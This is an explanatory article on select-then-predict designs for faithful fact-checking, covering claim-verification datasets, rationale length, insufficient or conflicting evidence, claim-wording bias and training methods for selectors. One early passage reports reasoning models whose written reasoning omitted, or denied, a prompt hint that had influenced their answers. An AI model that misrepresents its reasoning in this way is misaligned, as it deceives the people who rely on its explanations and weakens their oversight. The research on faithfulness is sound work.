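# Select-then-predict designs for faithful claim verification

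## Verdicts that depend only on the evidence shown

Claim verification is the task of checking a written claim against a body of text and giving a verdict of supported, refuted, or not enough information. In an automated fact-checking system, it follows the steps that pick out claims worth checking and search for relevant documents. *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2024) notes that most such systems use neural networks. A neural network's verdict comes with no explanation of how it was reached.

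Select-then-predict designs try to show which evidence a verdict depends on by splitting the system into two components. The selector reads all the evidence and extracts a short passage, called the rationale. The verdict model receives only the claim and the rationale, and issues the verdict. Anyone who reads the rationale has therefore seen all the evidence that the verdict model received.

The best-known dataset for the task is *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Annotators wrote short claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered many of them, for instance by negating a claim or swapping one name for another. In a separate pass, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled each of the 185,445 claims. For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that served as evidence. They followed more or less a select-then-predict rule for people, with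 a guideline that began "If I was given only the selected sentences" and had them judge whether those sentences gave strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim.

*Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) prints the FEVER claim "Joan Crawford has had four marriages" with part of its document. The correct verdict is supported, and the sentence "Crawford married four times." is enough to establish it. The next sentence lists three divorces and a last marriage that ended when her husband Alfred Steele died. That sentence is also enough on its own, if the reader adds three and one and takes "her" to mean Crawford. The rest of the passage covers the film star's withdrawal from public life after some unflattering photographs in 1974, her death in 1977, and her bad relations with her two older children.

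### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose a system returns "supported" for this claim and shows the sentence "Crawford married four times." as its explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation as plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The Crawford sentence is extremely plausible, but readers can't tell from the sentence alone whether it is faithful, because that depends on how the system works.

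The explanation could easily be false as an account of the verifier. A claim's wording often gives away its label. Claims that contain a negation word, for example, tend to be refuted. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) reports that a model that read only the claims got 63.7% of the verdicts right, with two labels to choose from, even though the dataset was built to limit this pattern. A verifier that relied on the pattern would find no negation in the Crawford claim and return "supported". A separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, would then receive the claim, the document and the verdict, and produce the sentence about four marriages. That sentence is true of Crawford, but it misdescribes the verifier, which would have returned "supported" even if the document had given her two husbands.

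Jacovi and Goldberg use this kind of generator as their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness. Eldifrawi and colleagues list this familiar arrangement among four types of fact-checking pipeline, and count the consistency between justification and verdict as an advantage. But that consistency can also make a bad verdict harder for a reader to catch, since a contradiction between the two would have been a warning.

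The reasoning that language models write out can also omit what influenced their answers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reviews experiments in which an answer suggested in the prompt shifted models' conclusions, but their written reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. In some cases, reasoning models denied having seen a hint that had demonstrably influenced their answers.

The harm an unfaithful explanation does depends on how people use it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. Sun (2026) treats fact-checking as a high-stakes setting and warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that unfaithful explanations can create unjustified confidence and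 hide the ways a model fails.

### The definition, and what follows from it

Write c for the claim and D for the evidence. The selector is a function s and the verdict model is a function g:

z = s(c, D)

y = g(c, z)

Here z is the rationale and y is the verdict. The selector makes a yes-or-no choice for each of the n sentences in D. These choices form the mask, and z is the text of the chosen sentences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the same two-step form for text classification in general, where there is no separate claim. In a related family of designs, z is a reasoning program, which is a list of explicit steps, and an executor that runs the steps replaces g.

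D does not appear in the second line, so evidence can reach the verdict model only as z. This restriction is the rationale bottleneck.

If two documents lead the selector to the same rationale for the same claim, the system returns the same verdict for both, assuming that g involves no randomness. For example, deleting or replacing the sentence about Crawford's children cannot change the verdict as long as the selector still returns "Crawford married four times." Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, call such a system faithful by construction. The predicting model had access only to the extracted text, so that text can be presented as the explanation however complicated the model is. They contrast this with heatmaps that colour each word by its attention weight. The network's internal representation of a word may already hold information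 from any other word in the document when that weight is computed, so the colours can mislead.

However, this guarantee holds only as long as the selection stays the same. The selector takes the whole document as input, so changing an unselected sentence may change the selection and, in turn, the verdict. Unselected text can thus influence the verdict indirectly, even though it is not a direct input.

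The rationale also does not explain why the selector chose it. The selector can be as opaque as any other neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that it may in effect decide the verdict from the full text, then pick a passage that will lead the verdict model to the same answer. It may even signal the verdict through its choice of sentences, regardless of their meaning, which is a form of leakage.

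The definition also doesn't establish which words of z affected the verdict. Glockner and colleagues describe their system's rationales as faithful only at the sentence level. A verdict model that reads "Crawford married four times." might match "four" in the sentence with "four" in the claim and ignore the rest, and so would accept the same sentence as proof that she had four children. The verdict model also always reads the claim, so the bottleneck doesn't prevent it from relying on the claim's wording.

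There is evidence that systems limited to selected evidence still rely on telltale phrases in the claim. The one-sentence systems of Glockner and colleagues scored about 90 out of 100 on ordinary FEVER test claims (measured by macro-averaged F1, which gives both labels equal weight). On 717 examples in which those phrases no longer point to the label, they scored 65 and 68. Some of that drop may come from other differences between the two sets. But a standard model that read the whole document scored 64.5 on the same examples, so restricting the evidence to one sentence had not eliminated the reliance on these phrases.

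Finally, z may be untrue, since the verdict concerns only the relation between a claim and a text. In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) label each pair of scientific claim and research abstract. They do not label the claim itself as true, because that would take a systematic review by experts. When they ran their system on claims about COVID-19, it found one abstract that supported a favourable response to the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir and another that reported failure. A verdict based on either abstract would be faithful. Extraction can also remove context that changes what a sentence means, which is one reason Glockner and colleagues recommend always showing the rationale inside its document.

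### From beer reviews to fact-checking datasets

The design goes back to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), which applied it to text classification. The paper's main test used beer reviews with star ratings for aspects such as look and smell. One component picked words from the review, and another predicted the rating from those words alone. The selected words, called the rationale, had to be short but sufficient for the prediction. For example, "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" would be enough to predict five stars for look.

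The two components learned together from the ratings, without any marked rationales. For appearance, the system selected 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those were in sentences that people had marked as being about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a baseline that used attention weights. Rating a beer review involves no separate claim, but in claim verification a sentence's relevance depends on the claim, so the selector has to read c as well as D.

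DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) gathered seven datasets with human-marked rationales, including FEVER, into one benchmark, *ERASER*. They regarded models that extract discrete snippets as inherently faithful, so they scored those models' rationales only on agreement with the human ones. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against accepting such claims without testing and want the same tests for every kind of explanation. DeYoung and colleagues are right about the narrow guarantee that the verdict depends only on the extracted snippets, because it follows from the model's architecture and one can check it by inspecting that architecture. Anything more that a reader infers from a rationale needs a test.

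The ERASER version of FEVER is much simpler than the original. DeYoung and colleagues removed every claim labeled "not enough information" and every claim whose evidence spans more than one document, which left 110,190 claims and two labels. The system is given the right document, which averages about 12 sentences. Glockner and colleagues count 96,702 of the 97,957 training claims as needing only a single sentence of evidence, so a verifier that can pass on only one sentence is hardly limited by that restriction on this dataset. The dataset also leaves out the most awkward case for select-then-predict designs, because it is unclear what a selector should extract to show that evidence is missing. The original FEVER offers little help with this, since its annotators recorded no evidence for such claims.

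Other datasets fill some of these gaps:

- SciFact, the dataset of Wadden and colleagues, has 1,409 expert-written scientific claims and 5,183 abstracts to check them against, with rationales of at most three sentences. The system they published with it is itself a select-then-predict design.
- HoVer has about 26,000 claims that need evidence from as many as four Wikipedia articles. Jiang and colleagues merged "refuted" and "not enough information" into "not supported", because a second annotator matched the majority label only 63% of the time with three labels and 90% with two.
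- FEVEROUS, by Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *FEVEROUS*, has 87,026 claims with evidence in sentences, table cells or both, and it includes evidence for the claims that lack enough information.
- MultiRC, by Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Beyond the Surface*, is a reading-comprehension test whose questions require several sentences. It has nothing to do with fact-checking, but ERASER pairs each question with a candidate answer and asks whether the answer is true or false, which gives it the same shape.

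Scores on these datasets are not directly comparable, and their labels differ in meaning. For example, the claim "Shakira is Canadian" might be paired with a sentence that calls her a Colombian singer. Under the FEVER guidelines, the label is "not enough information", because people can hold two citizenships. Under the FEVEROUS guidelines, it is "refuted", because a reader of that evidence would feel misled by the claim. Each verdict is correct under its own guidelines, but the rationale does not show which convention the verdict model follows.

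### What a fact-checker can do with the guarantee

Jacovi and Goldberg name three uses for an extracted explanation: disputing a decision, debugging the system, and taking advice from it, which includes deciding how far to trust it.

Suppose the system returns "refuted" for the Crawford claim and shows the sentence about her children. An editor can object that it ignored the sentence about her marriages. If it had shown "Crawford married four times" and still returned "refuted", the editor could object that the sentence proves the opposite. If the explanation were unfaithful, both objections might fail to address how the system reached its verdict, because the displayed sentence may have played no part in it.

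The same split lets a developer distinguish a bad selection from a bad reading of a good selection, which need different repairs. It also exposes verdicts that are right by luck. The one-sentence system that Glockner and colleagues trained without human rationales got 90.1% of verdicts right on ERASER's FEVER, but it both got the verdict right and showed a complete human-marked rationale only 72.2% of the time. Some of the difference is surely good evidence that the annotators overlooked. Thorne and colleagues found that their regular annotators caught about 72% of the evidence found by experts who had no suggested time limit. Still, the developer can read those cases, which an accuracy figure alone would not identify.

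The argument for faithfulness is less clear-cut when it comes to trust. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with those highlights, although the highlights have no connection to how the system works. A reader who only wants to know about Joan Crawford can check the sentence against the claim in a few seconds, however the system chose that sentence. Faithfulness matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on the system for the next thousand claims, most of which nobody will read.

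## Choosing what the verdict model is allowed to read

The rationale bottleneck restricts the verdict model to the claim and z. It does not specify what units make up z, how many the selector may pick, or what the selector should return when the document has no good evidence or has good evidence for both verdicts.

### Words, sentences or passages

The beer-review system of Lei and colleagues selected individual words. Small units show the reader more exactly which text reached the predictor, but a word can change its meaning without the words around it. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a film review. The selector picks "life-affirming" but drops the "not" before it, so the prediction rests on the opposite of what the reviewer meant. The risk is probably greater in claim verification, where a single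 "not" or "former" can decide the verdict.

One remedy is to select an unbroken span. Jain and colleagues compared such spans to sets of the highest-scoring words from anywhere in the text. On MultiRC, crowd workers rated the spans 3.68 out of 5 for readability and the scattered words 2.50. The gap was smaller for film reviews, where the spans scored 3.88 and the scattered words 3.63.

Glockner and colleagues chose whole sentences as a compromise, because a sentence carries enough meaning to be useful but still limits what the verdict model receives. The drawback is that the guarantee holds only for whole sentences.

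A sentence taken out of context also loses what its pronouns refer to. If a verdict model is given only "Her first three marriages ended in divorce," its verdict depends on the assumption that "her" means Crawford, which is usually safe on a page about Crawford. But if the page also included "She married five times" about a rival actress, the model could wrongly label the claim about Crawford's four marriages as refuted. Glockner and colleagues warn that malicious writers could exploit this, especially when a system can combine sentences from different places.

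Current language models still run into the problem. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave open models short packets of evidence for 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. One claim named two men who threw bacon at a mosque and got eight months in jail. The evidence described "the pair" and their sentences but didn't name them. A 9-billion-parameter model returned "supported", matching the dataset's label. A 27-billion-parameter model from the same family returned "not enough information" because nothing tied those names to the event. Both verdicts are defensible, and one more sentence of context might have settled which was right.

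The selector can supply that context by also returning the sentence that introduces the person. *Exploring Faithful Rationale for Multi-hop Fact Verification via Salience-Aware Graph Learning* (Si, Zhu and Zhou, 2022) includes a FEVEROUS claim that May Wafic Sardouk represented Lebanon at the 1988 Olympics in Seoul, Korea, and came sixth in her heat. The key sentence begins with "She", so the marked rationale also includes the sentence that introduces Sardouk, along with a sentence that places Seoul in South Korea and two table cells. A selector that scores each sentence separately may miss the one about Seoul, which matters only in combination with the others.

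Another option is to rewrite each unit so that it stands alone. Si and colleagues do this for table cells with a fixed template that adds the page and the column header to the value. Rewriting sentences is riskier because a model that fills in the missing names has to read the surrounding document, which makes it a second component that could pass on more than it should.

*MultiVerS* (2021), a system for scientific claims, bases its verdict on the full document because relevant information often lies outside the rationale. This removes the bottleneck, so the verdict can depend on sentences the system doesn't highlight. Selecting whole paragraphs is a compromise. More pronouns keep their referents than when single sentences are selected, but the reader has to check more text and learns less about which part of it affected the verdict.

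Whatever the unit, the verdict model should receive its text rather than a representation the selector computed while reading the whole document, because that representation could carry information from unselected sentences. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, apply the mask at every layer of the verdict model to keep unselected sentences out. The system of Si and colleagues has no such barrier. Its pieces of evidence exchange information through a graph network, and the verdict then uses a weighted sum over all of them. Its rationales may still be good, but they aren't faithful by construction.

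### How much to select

Paranjape and colleagues set a target share of sentences to select, π, for each dataset. The selector gives each sentence a probability of being selected, and a penalty in training keeps those probabilities close to π. At test time the system takes the highest-scoring sentences up to that share. They used 20% for FEVER, or two to three sentences in a typical ERASER document.

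An explicit target length proved useful because a simple penalty on length tends to make rationales too short. Paranjape and colleagues also trained a version that penalised only rationales longer than the target. It selected 11% of sentences on average on MultiRC, where the target was 25%, and 4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the target was 20%. Their own method selected 26% and 22%. Jain and colleagues found that two earlier systems tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so they imposed a fixed rationale length at test time.

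Raising π on FEVER made the verdicts more accurate but reduced the overlap with human rationales, which are short. When the share is fixed, the amount of selected text also grows with the document, whether or not there is more evidence. If one sentence is enough to settle a claim, selecting 20% of a fifty-sentence article gives the verdict model that sentence and nine others.

A fixed number of sentences avoids this but fails when claims differ in how much evidence they need. Every MultiRC question needs at least two sentences, so a one-sentence system can never show a complete rationale there, and 6,684 of the 24,029 training examples need three or more. Allowing more sentences takes much more computation if the system scores every combination, because twelve sentences make 66 pairs and 220 triples. Glockner and colleagues stopped at two, and their systems trained without human rationales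 chose a pair in at most 1.3% of cases. The researchers attribute this partly to the crude way they combined the two sentences.

The rationale's length can also vary by case, up to a limit. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) used the fixed lengths of Jain and colleagues as upper limits and found that most of the longer texts didn't need the full length. In one setting on MultiRC, the average rationale was about 20 tokens shorter. This seems the most sensible arrangement for claim verification, with a limit high enough for claims that need several sentences.

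There is less reason to make rationales as short as possible. Shen and colleagues asked crowd workers to guess whether film reviews were positive or negative from extracts of different lengths. Their guesses matched the model's label 61% of the time with the shortest extracts, which were 10% of the text, and 63% of the time with the same number of randomly chosen words. The benefit of longer extracts levelled off at around 40% of the text. The study used only film reviews and hid the rest of each one, so the 40% figure shouldn't be applied to a fact-checker who sees the rationale highlighted in its document. The results still undermine the assumption that the shortest sufficient rationale is the easiest to understand.

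### When the evidence does not settle the claim

For a supported or refuted claim, the selector should return the sentences that settle it. For "not enough information", the selector has nothing comparable to extract, because the verdict is justified when no sentence in the whole document settles the claim.

Researchers have often avoided the problem. Si and colleagues deleted these claims from their data, as DeYoung and colleagues had done for ERASER. The SciFact task includes them, but according to *Scientific Claim Verification with VERT5ERINI* (2020), systems must provide rationale sentences only when the verdict is "supported" or "refuted".

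That rule makes it natural for the selector to return nothing when it finds nothing relevant. The verdict model then computes g(c, ∅), where ∅ is the empty rationale, and sees only the claim. If it has learned to return "not enough information" for an empty rationale, the selector, which has read the full text, has already determined the verdict. The bottleneck is technically intact, but the reader gets an empty explanation for a decision made by the selector, whose choices the design doesn't explain.

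It is better for the selector to always return the closest sentences it can find and for the verdict model to judge whether they are sufficient. For the claim "Joan Crawford had four children", the closest sentence in her document mentions her bad relations with "her two older children", which implies that there were younger ones but not how many. A reader who sees that sentence next to "not enough information" can understand the verdict and agree with it. The reader still has to trust that the selector didn't miss a sentence giving the number, or search the document for one.

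Pavlíček and colleagues tested a system that keeps this kind of record. Two language models propose quotations as evidence for or against the claim. A third model, the auditor, judges what each quotation establishes without being told which side proposed it. Fixed rules then determine the verdict. If the system accepts no quotation, it abstains, which counts as "not enough information". With the 9-billion-parameter model in every role, it accepted no quotation for 132 of the 300 claims. The dataset labels only 34 of those "not enough information".

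The rejected quotations can expose such mistakes. One claim was that tourism made up 24% of Kenya's GDP, but the evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. In one version of the system, both proposing models quoted all three figures and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. A rule about time periods then blocked the finding because the claim didn't mention a period. Anyone who saw the three figures beside a verdict of "not enough information" would notice that something had gone wrong, which an empty rationale would have hidden.

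A verdict model needs training examples with insufficient evidence, and a builder can make them by deleting the evidence from supported and refuted claims. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, did this with FEVER and trained a language model to answer "not enough information" with an empty rationale. The deletion has to include evidence that annotators didn't mark. For example, if they had marked only "Crawford married four times", removing it would leave the next sentence, which lists the four marriages, and the training label would be wrong. Deng and colleagues had three language models look for unmarked evidence and also removed the sentences that most of them picked. The same examples would work for a selector that returns the closest remaining sentences instead of an empty rationale.

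Without the label, these cases end up under one of the other verdicts. Glockner and colleagues removed the evidence that people had marked in MultiRC documents and reran a standard classifier that had to call each answer true or false. It recognised 81.8% of the false answers but only 28.4% of the true ones, so "false" had apparently become the default for answers without support. The rationales are consistent with this. When their one-sentence system, trained without human rationales, correctly called an answer true, 79.4% of the sentences it selected were ones that people had marked, compared with 36.2% when it correctly called an answer false. A verifier with just two verdicts may likewise return "refuted" because it found no support, and display a more or less arbitrary sentence as the refutation.

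### When the evidence points both ways

The one-sentence system of Glockner and colleagues gives every sentence a score for each possible verdict. Write s(i, y) for the score of sentence i and verdict y. The system returns the pair with the highest score:

(i\*, y\*) = argmax s(i, y), over all sentences i and verdicts y

Suppose one sentence supports a claim with a score of 4.1 and another refutes it with a score of 4.3. The system shows only the second sentence and returns "refuted". Choosing the highest-scoring sentence therefore determines the verdict, and the reader never learns that the document also contained strong support for the claim. A separate verdict model wouldn't help much, because it would receive only the chosen sentence.

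This weakness shows up in film reviews, which can contain evidence for both sides, but not in FEVER or MultiRC, whose documents contain evidence for only one. Glockner and colleagues print part of a negative review that praises the actors for several sentences before concluding that "the film ultimately fails". Trained without human rationales, their system recognised 93% of negative reviews but only 32% of positive ones, even though the training data had equal numbers of both. This is partly because, when trained on such mixed reviews, the system has to learn either to call a sentence of plain praise negative or to lower its confidence in praise generally, and both make it worse at recognising positive reviews. Paranjape and colleagues saw similar errors in their system, which can select several sentences. Their system judged a negative review of *Babe: Pig in the City* positive, partly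 because of sentences that praised the first film.

A selector can avoid favoring one verdict by returning the strongest sentences for each and leaving the verdict model to weigh them. If the document is one-sided, this wastes some space on weak sentences. The possible verdicts also need to include one for evidence that disagrees, such as AVeriTeC's "conflicting evidence".

Giving a model both sides of the evidence is not enough for it to recognise a conflict. Pavlíček and colleagues' sample included 45 conflicting claims, of which four language models that read the full packets got 7, 1, 1 and 0 right. The system with opposing roles got none right in any version. It returns "conflicting" only when the auditor accepts quotations on both sides, which happened in 2 of the 958 cases where it reached a verdict. These were fairly small open models with their reasoning mode switched off, and stronger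 ones may do better. But Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system in the dataset's second shared competition scored above 0.1 on the "conflicting" label.

### What gets past the bottleneck

The verdict model also reads the claim, and in FEVER the claim alone reveals a lot.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained the pretrained language model BERT on FEVER claims without evidence. It got 61.7% of verdicts right, where always giving the same answer would get 33.3%. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports 61.5% for a similar model, RoBERTa. With "not enough information" removed, that claim-only model reached 79.1%, compared with 92.2% for the same model with evidence.

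To find the phrases responsible, Schuster and colleagues scored each phrase w for each verdict l by

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

The logarithm is large when the phrase makes the verdict much more likely than usual. The factor p(w, l) keeps rare phrases from dominating the list. The top phrases for "refuted" were "did not", "yet to", "does not", "refused to" and "failed to". In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" and 90% of the occurrences of "yet to" were in refuted claims.

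They then built a test set in which such phrases are useless. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair with the same verdict but contrary facts, and crossed the two. One set of four concerns a man named Stanley Williams:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| He stayed in Cuba his whole life | He belonged to a Los Angeles street gang | Refuted |
| He moved from Cuba to California at 15 | He was born in Havana and never left the country | Refuted |
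| He stayed in Cuba his whole life | He was born in Havana and never left the country | Supported |
| He moved from Cuba to California at 15 | He belonged to a Los Angeles street gang | Supported |

Every claim appears once with each verdict, so a verifier that ignores the evidence can get only half of the pairs right. Some labels are questionable. For example, Williams's membership in a Los Angeles gang is weak evidence that he moved there at 15. But two annotators who checked 285 of the 956 pairs agreed with the labels 94% of the time. Three verifiers that scored 81% to 86% on ordinary FEVER claims scored 56% to 59% on the new pairs.

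Glockner and colleagues took their hard examples from this symmetric test set, and their one-sentence systems did little better on them than plain BERT. BERT had a macro-F1 of 64.5, the sentence-selecting system 65.1, and the version trained with human rationales 67.8. Even the larger gain is uncertain, because that version's scores had a standard deviation of 3.7 across training runs. The system could choose no sentence and judge the claim alone, which would have made its reliance on the claim's wording visible, but it rarely did. It could therefore display a relevant sentence for a verdict that came largely from a phrase such as "did not".

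Changing the training data or objective helps somewhat. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to training claims whose verdict went against their give-away phrases, which raised BERT's accuracy from 58.3% to 61.6% on the new pairs but lowered it from 86.2% to 84.6% on ordinary ones. The best method compared in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) scored 66.25% on the symmetric set, still 18 points below its ordinary score. Claims that people make in real life should give away less about their verdict, and according to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, the bias in FEVER's artificial claims is the more serious problem. A model trained on FEVER will still pick up that bias.

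A pretrained verdict model may also return "supported" because it remembers the fact, whatever the rationale contains. Deng and colleagues measured this by deleting the sentences that a language model had cited for its verdict and asking again. On FEVER, GPT-4o-mini kept about 45% of its original accuracy and Llama 3.1 8B about 56%. A version of Llama fine-tuned in the standard way kept 89%, though its training data had no examples where "not enough information" was the right answer. Some of this persistence is legitimate, since the remaining text may contain other evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues replaced all the annotated evidence with passages written for other claims. Their 9-billion-parameter model still reached a verdict other than "not enough information" on 43 of 300 claims, and 33 of those verdicts were unchanged. The 27-billion-parameter model did so on 21, with 17 unchanged. Bakke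 and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, found that Llama 3.1 reached a verdict on about half of their claims with no evidence. Training on examples with the evidence removed greatly reduces the problem. The Llama model that Deng and colleagues trained this way kept less than 1% of its accuracy after the deletion, and it still got 95.7% of FEVER verdicts right with the evidence in place.

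## Training the selector and the verdict model

A training set for claim verification usually gives the correct verdict for each claim but not the sentences the selector should have picked. The selector's yes-or-no choices are also awkward to learn. A neural network normally learns from the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each parameter would change the error. A tiny change in the selector usually leaves the selection exactly as it was, so the gradient is no help. Researchers have found several ways around this:

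| Training method | Example | Needs human-marked evidence? | How the two components learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled masks | Lei and colleagues | No | Together |
| Target selection rate | Paranjape and colleagues | Optional | Together |
| Importance scores | Jain and colleagues | Optional | Separately |
| Marked evidence | DeYoung and colleagues; Wadden and colleagues | Yes | Separately |
| One loss per sentence | Glockner and colleagues | Optional | As a single network |

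### Sampled masks

The selector of Lei and colleagues gives each word a probability of being selected and then draws a mask at random from those probabilities. Each mask m has a cost:

cost(m) = prediction error + λ₁ · (words selected) + λ₂ · (switches between selected and unselected)

For beer reviews, the prediction error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. A claim verifier would use the negative log of the probability that the verdict model gives to the correct verdict. The λ₁ term keeps rationales short, and the λ₂ term keeps the selected words together by penalising each switch between selected and unselected words. Selecting three neighbouring words in the middle of a text takes two switches, while selecting three scattered ones takes six.

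Training minimises the expected cost, which is the average over all possible masks weighted by their probability. Even a document of 12 sentences has 4,096 possible masks, and a beer review of average length, at 145 words, has 2¹⁴⁵. The system therefore samples a few masks and estimates the selector's gradient from them:

gradient = average of cost(m) · ∇ log p(m)

Training with this estimate, known as REINFORCE, makes high-loss masks less likely relative to low-loss ones. The verdict model learns from the same samples by ordinary backpropagation.

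The selector gets only one number for each mask, and that number doesn't show which of the selected words helped. Results can therefore depend heavily on the random seed. When Jain and colleagues trained this system five times to classify sentences from film reviews, changing only the seed, its scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. They also had to search extensively for good values of λ₁ and λ₂.

DeYoung and colleagues trained this method on ERASER's version of FEVER without marked evidence. It got a verdict score of 0.718, but its rationales had no overlap with the human ones. Adding marked evidence to the training raised the overlap to 0.234 and left the verdict score almost unchanged at 0.719. A model that reads only the claim can do about as well on this data, so the rationales probably contributed little to the verdicts.

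From the start of training, the selector also needs a competent verdict model to learn which sentences are useful, but the verdict model needs useful sentences to become competent. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) calls this a "chicken and egg" dilemma and finds it especially severe for small models. Its remedy is to train the small model to imitate the rationales of a larger model that has already learned the task.

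Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced REINFORCE with masks that have a usable gradient. Each word's mask value can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. The selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, for each word. The system draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes:

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

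t = l + (r − l) · k

m = min(1, max(0, t))

The constants l and r lie just outside the range from 0 to 1, for instance at −0.1 and 1.1. The last line then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives a mask value of 0, u = 0.5 gives 0.575, and u = 0.9 gives 1. Because all the randomness is in u, the intermediate values change smoothly with a and b, and the ordinary gradient works.

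This version also lets the builder set a target length for the selected text. The expected number of words with a non-zero mask has an exact formula, and training adjusts the weight of the length penalty, raising it when the model selects too much text and lowering it when it selects too little. With a target of 13% of the words for a beer's look, the system selected 13%, and 98.1% of those words were in sentences that people had marked.

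At test time, the system gives each word its most likely value, which can be 0, 1 or a fraction in between. If the value is a fraction, the system multiplies the word's representation by it. This can weaken the rationale bottleneck, because the selector computes the fraction from the whole text and the fraction can therefore pass information about unselected words to the verdict model. The reader sees that the word is highlighted but does not see the fraction. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 at test time prevents this leak, but the builder then has to check that the verdict model still works.

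Jain and colleagues warn that masking words by multiplying them by zero can also disrupt the training of transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. For this reason, *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) ran the method on an older recurrent network, as BERT did no better even after tuning.

### A target selection rate

Paranjape and colleagues start from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing an input X into a shorter version Z that still predicts the answer Y. It minimises

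I(X, Z) − β · I(Z, Y)

where I measures how much one variable reveals about the other, and β sets how much prediction matters relative to compression. Neither quantity is practical to compute for text, so they derive an approximation. Write pⱼ for the probability that the selector picks sentence j, and π for the target share of sentences. The loss is then

loss = average of [−log g(y | c, z)] + β · Σⱼ KL(pⱼ, π)

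KL(p, π) = p · log(p/π) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − π))

The average is over sampled masks, and g(y | c, z) is the probability that the verdict model gives to the correct verdict. In this second formula, β weights the compression penalty.

Suppose π is 0.2. A sentence with p = 0.2 has no penalty, one with p = 0.9 has a penalty of 1.15, and one with p = 0.01 has a penalty of 0.18. The selector therefore learns to give a sentence a high probability only if selecting it improves the verdict enough to offset the large penalty. Ruling a sentence out also carries a small penalty, whereas an ordinary length penalty falls with every deletion until the rationale is empty.

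The name is somewhat misleading, because the penalty limits how much the mask depends on the document, not how much the selected sentences reveal. Paranjape and colleagues note that a mask that always selects everything is also independent of the document. They avoid that outcome by setting π below 0.5.

Training the system with REINFORCE proved unstable, so it is trained with soft masks. Gumbel-Softmax creates these masks by adding random noise to each sentence's score and converting the result to a value between 0 and 1. At test time, the system drops these fractional values and passes its top-ranked sentences whole to the verdict model.

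Verdict labels are enough to train the model. If some examples also have marked evidence, a term that rewards high probabilities for the marked sentences can replace the penalty. With evidence marked in a quarter of the FEVER training examples, overlap with human rationales rose from 42.7 to 63.9 out of 100. The version trained without marked evidence still depended partly on human rationales, because the researchers chose its settings by measuring overlap with them on the development set. Someone with no marked evidence would have to choose the settings another way.

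### Importance scores

Jain and colleagues avoid joint training altogether. Their method is called FRESH, and for claim verification it would work as follows:

1. Train a support model to predict the verdict from the claim and the full document.
2. Use it to score the importance of each word in the document.
3. Turn the scores into a rationale, by taking either the k highest-scoring words or the unbroken span of k words with the highest total.
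4. Optionally, train a separate extractor to reproduce these selections from the text.
5. Train a new verdict model on the rationales and the correct verdicts.

They tested two kinds of score. One is the attention from BERT's summary token to each word in the second-to-last layer, averaged over the attention heads. The other uses gradients to indicate how sensitive the support model's prediction is to each word. They set k to the average length of human rationales, rounded to the nearest 10% of the text, or to 20% where there were no human rationales.

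Attention scores are weak explanations, but that matters less here because they only help to choose the text, and even bad scores leave the guarantee intact. Bad scores can still produce a useless rationale. For example, if the support model based its verdict on a phrase in the claim such as "did not", its scores for the document may be close to arbitrary.

Separate training is much more stable. On the film-review sentences, the jointly trained system's scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.83, while attention-based FRESH stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. The drawback is that the selector never learns which evidence helps the new verdict model. Step 4 lets the builder retire the support model after training and mix human-marked evidence with the automatic selections. Without that step, the system has to run the support model on every new claim and discard its verdict.

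### Marked evidence

If people have already marked the evidence, the selector can learn from it directly. DeYoung and colleagues' pipeline for ERASER uses two BERT models. The first learns to distinguish marked sentences from unmarked ones, with a fresh random sample of unmarked sentences in each pass through the data. The second learns to predict the verdict from the marked sentences. The models share no parameters, and neither affects the other's training.

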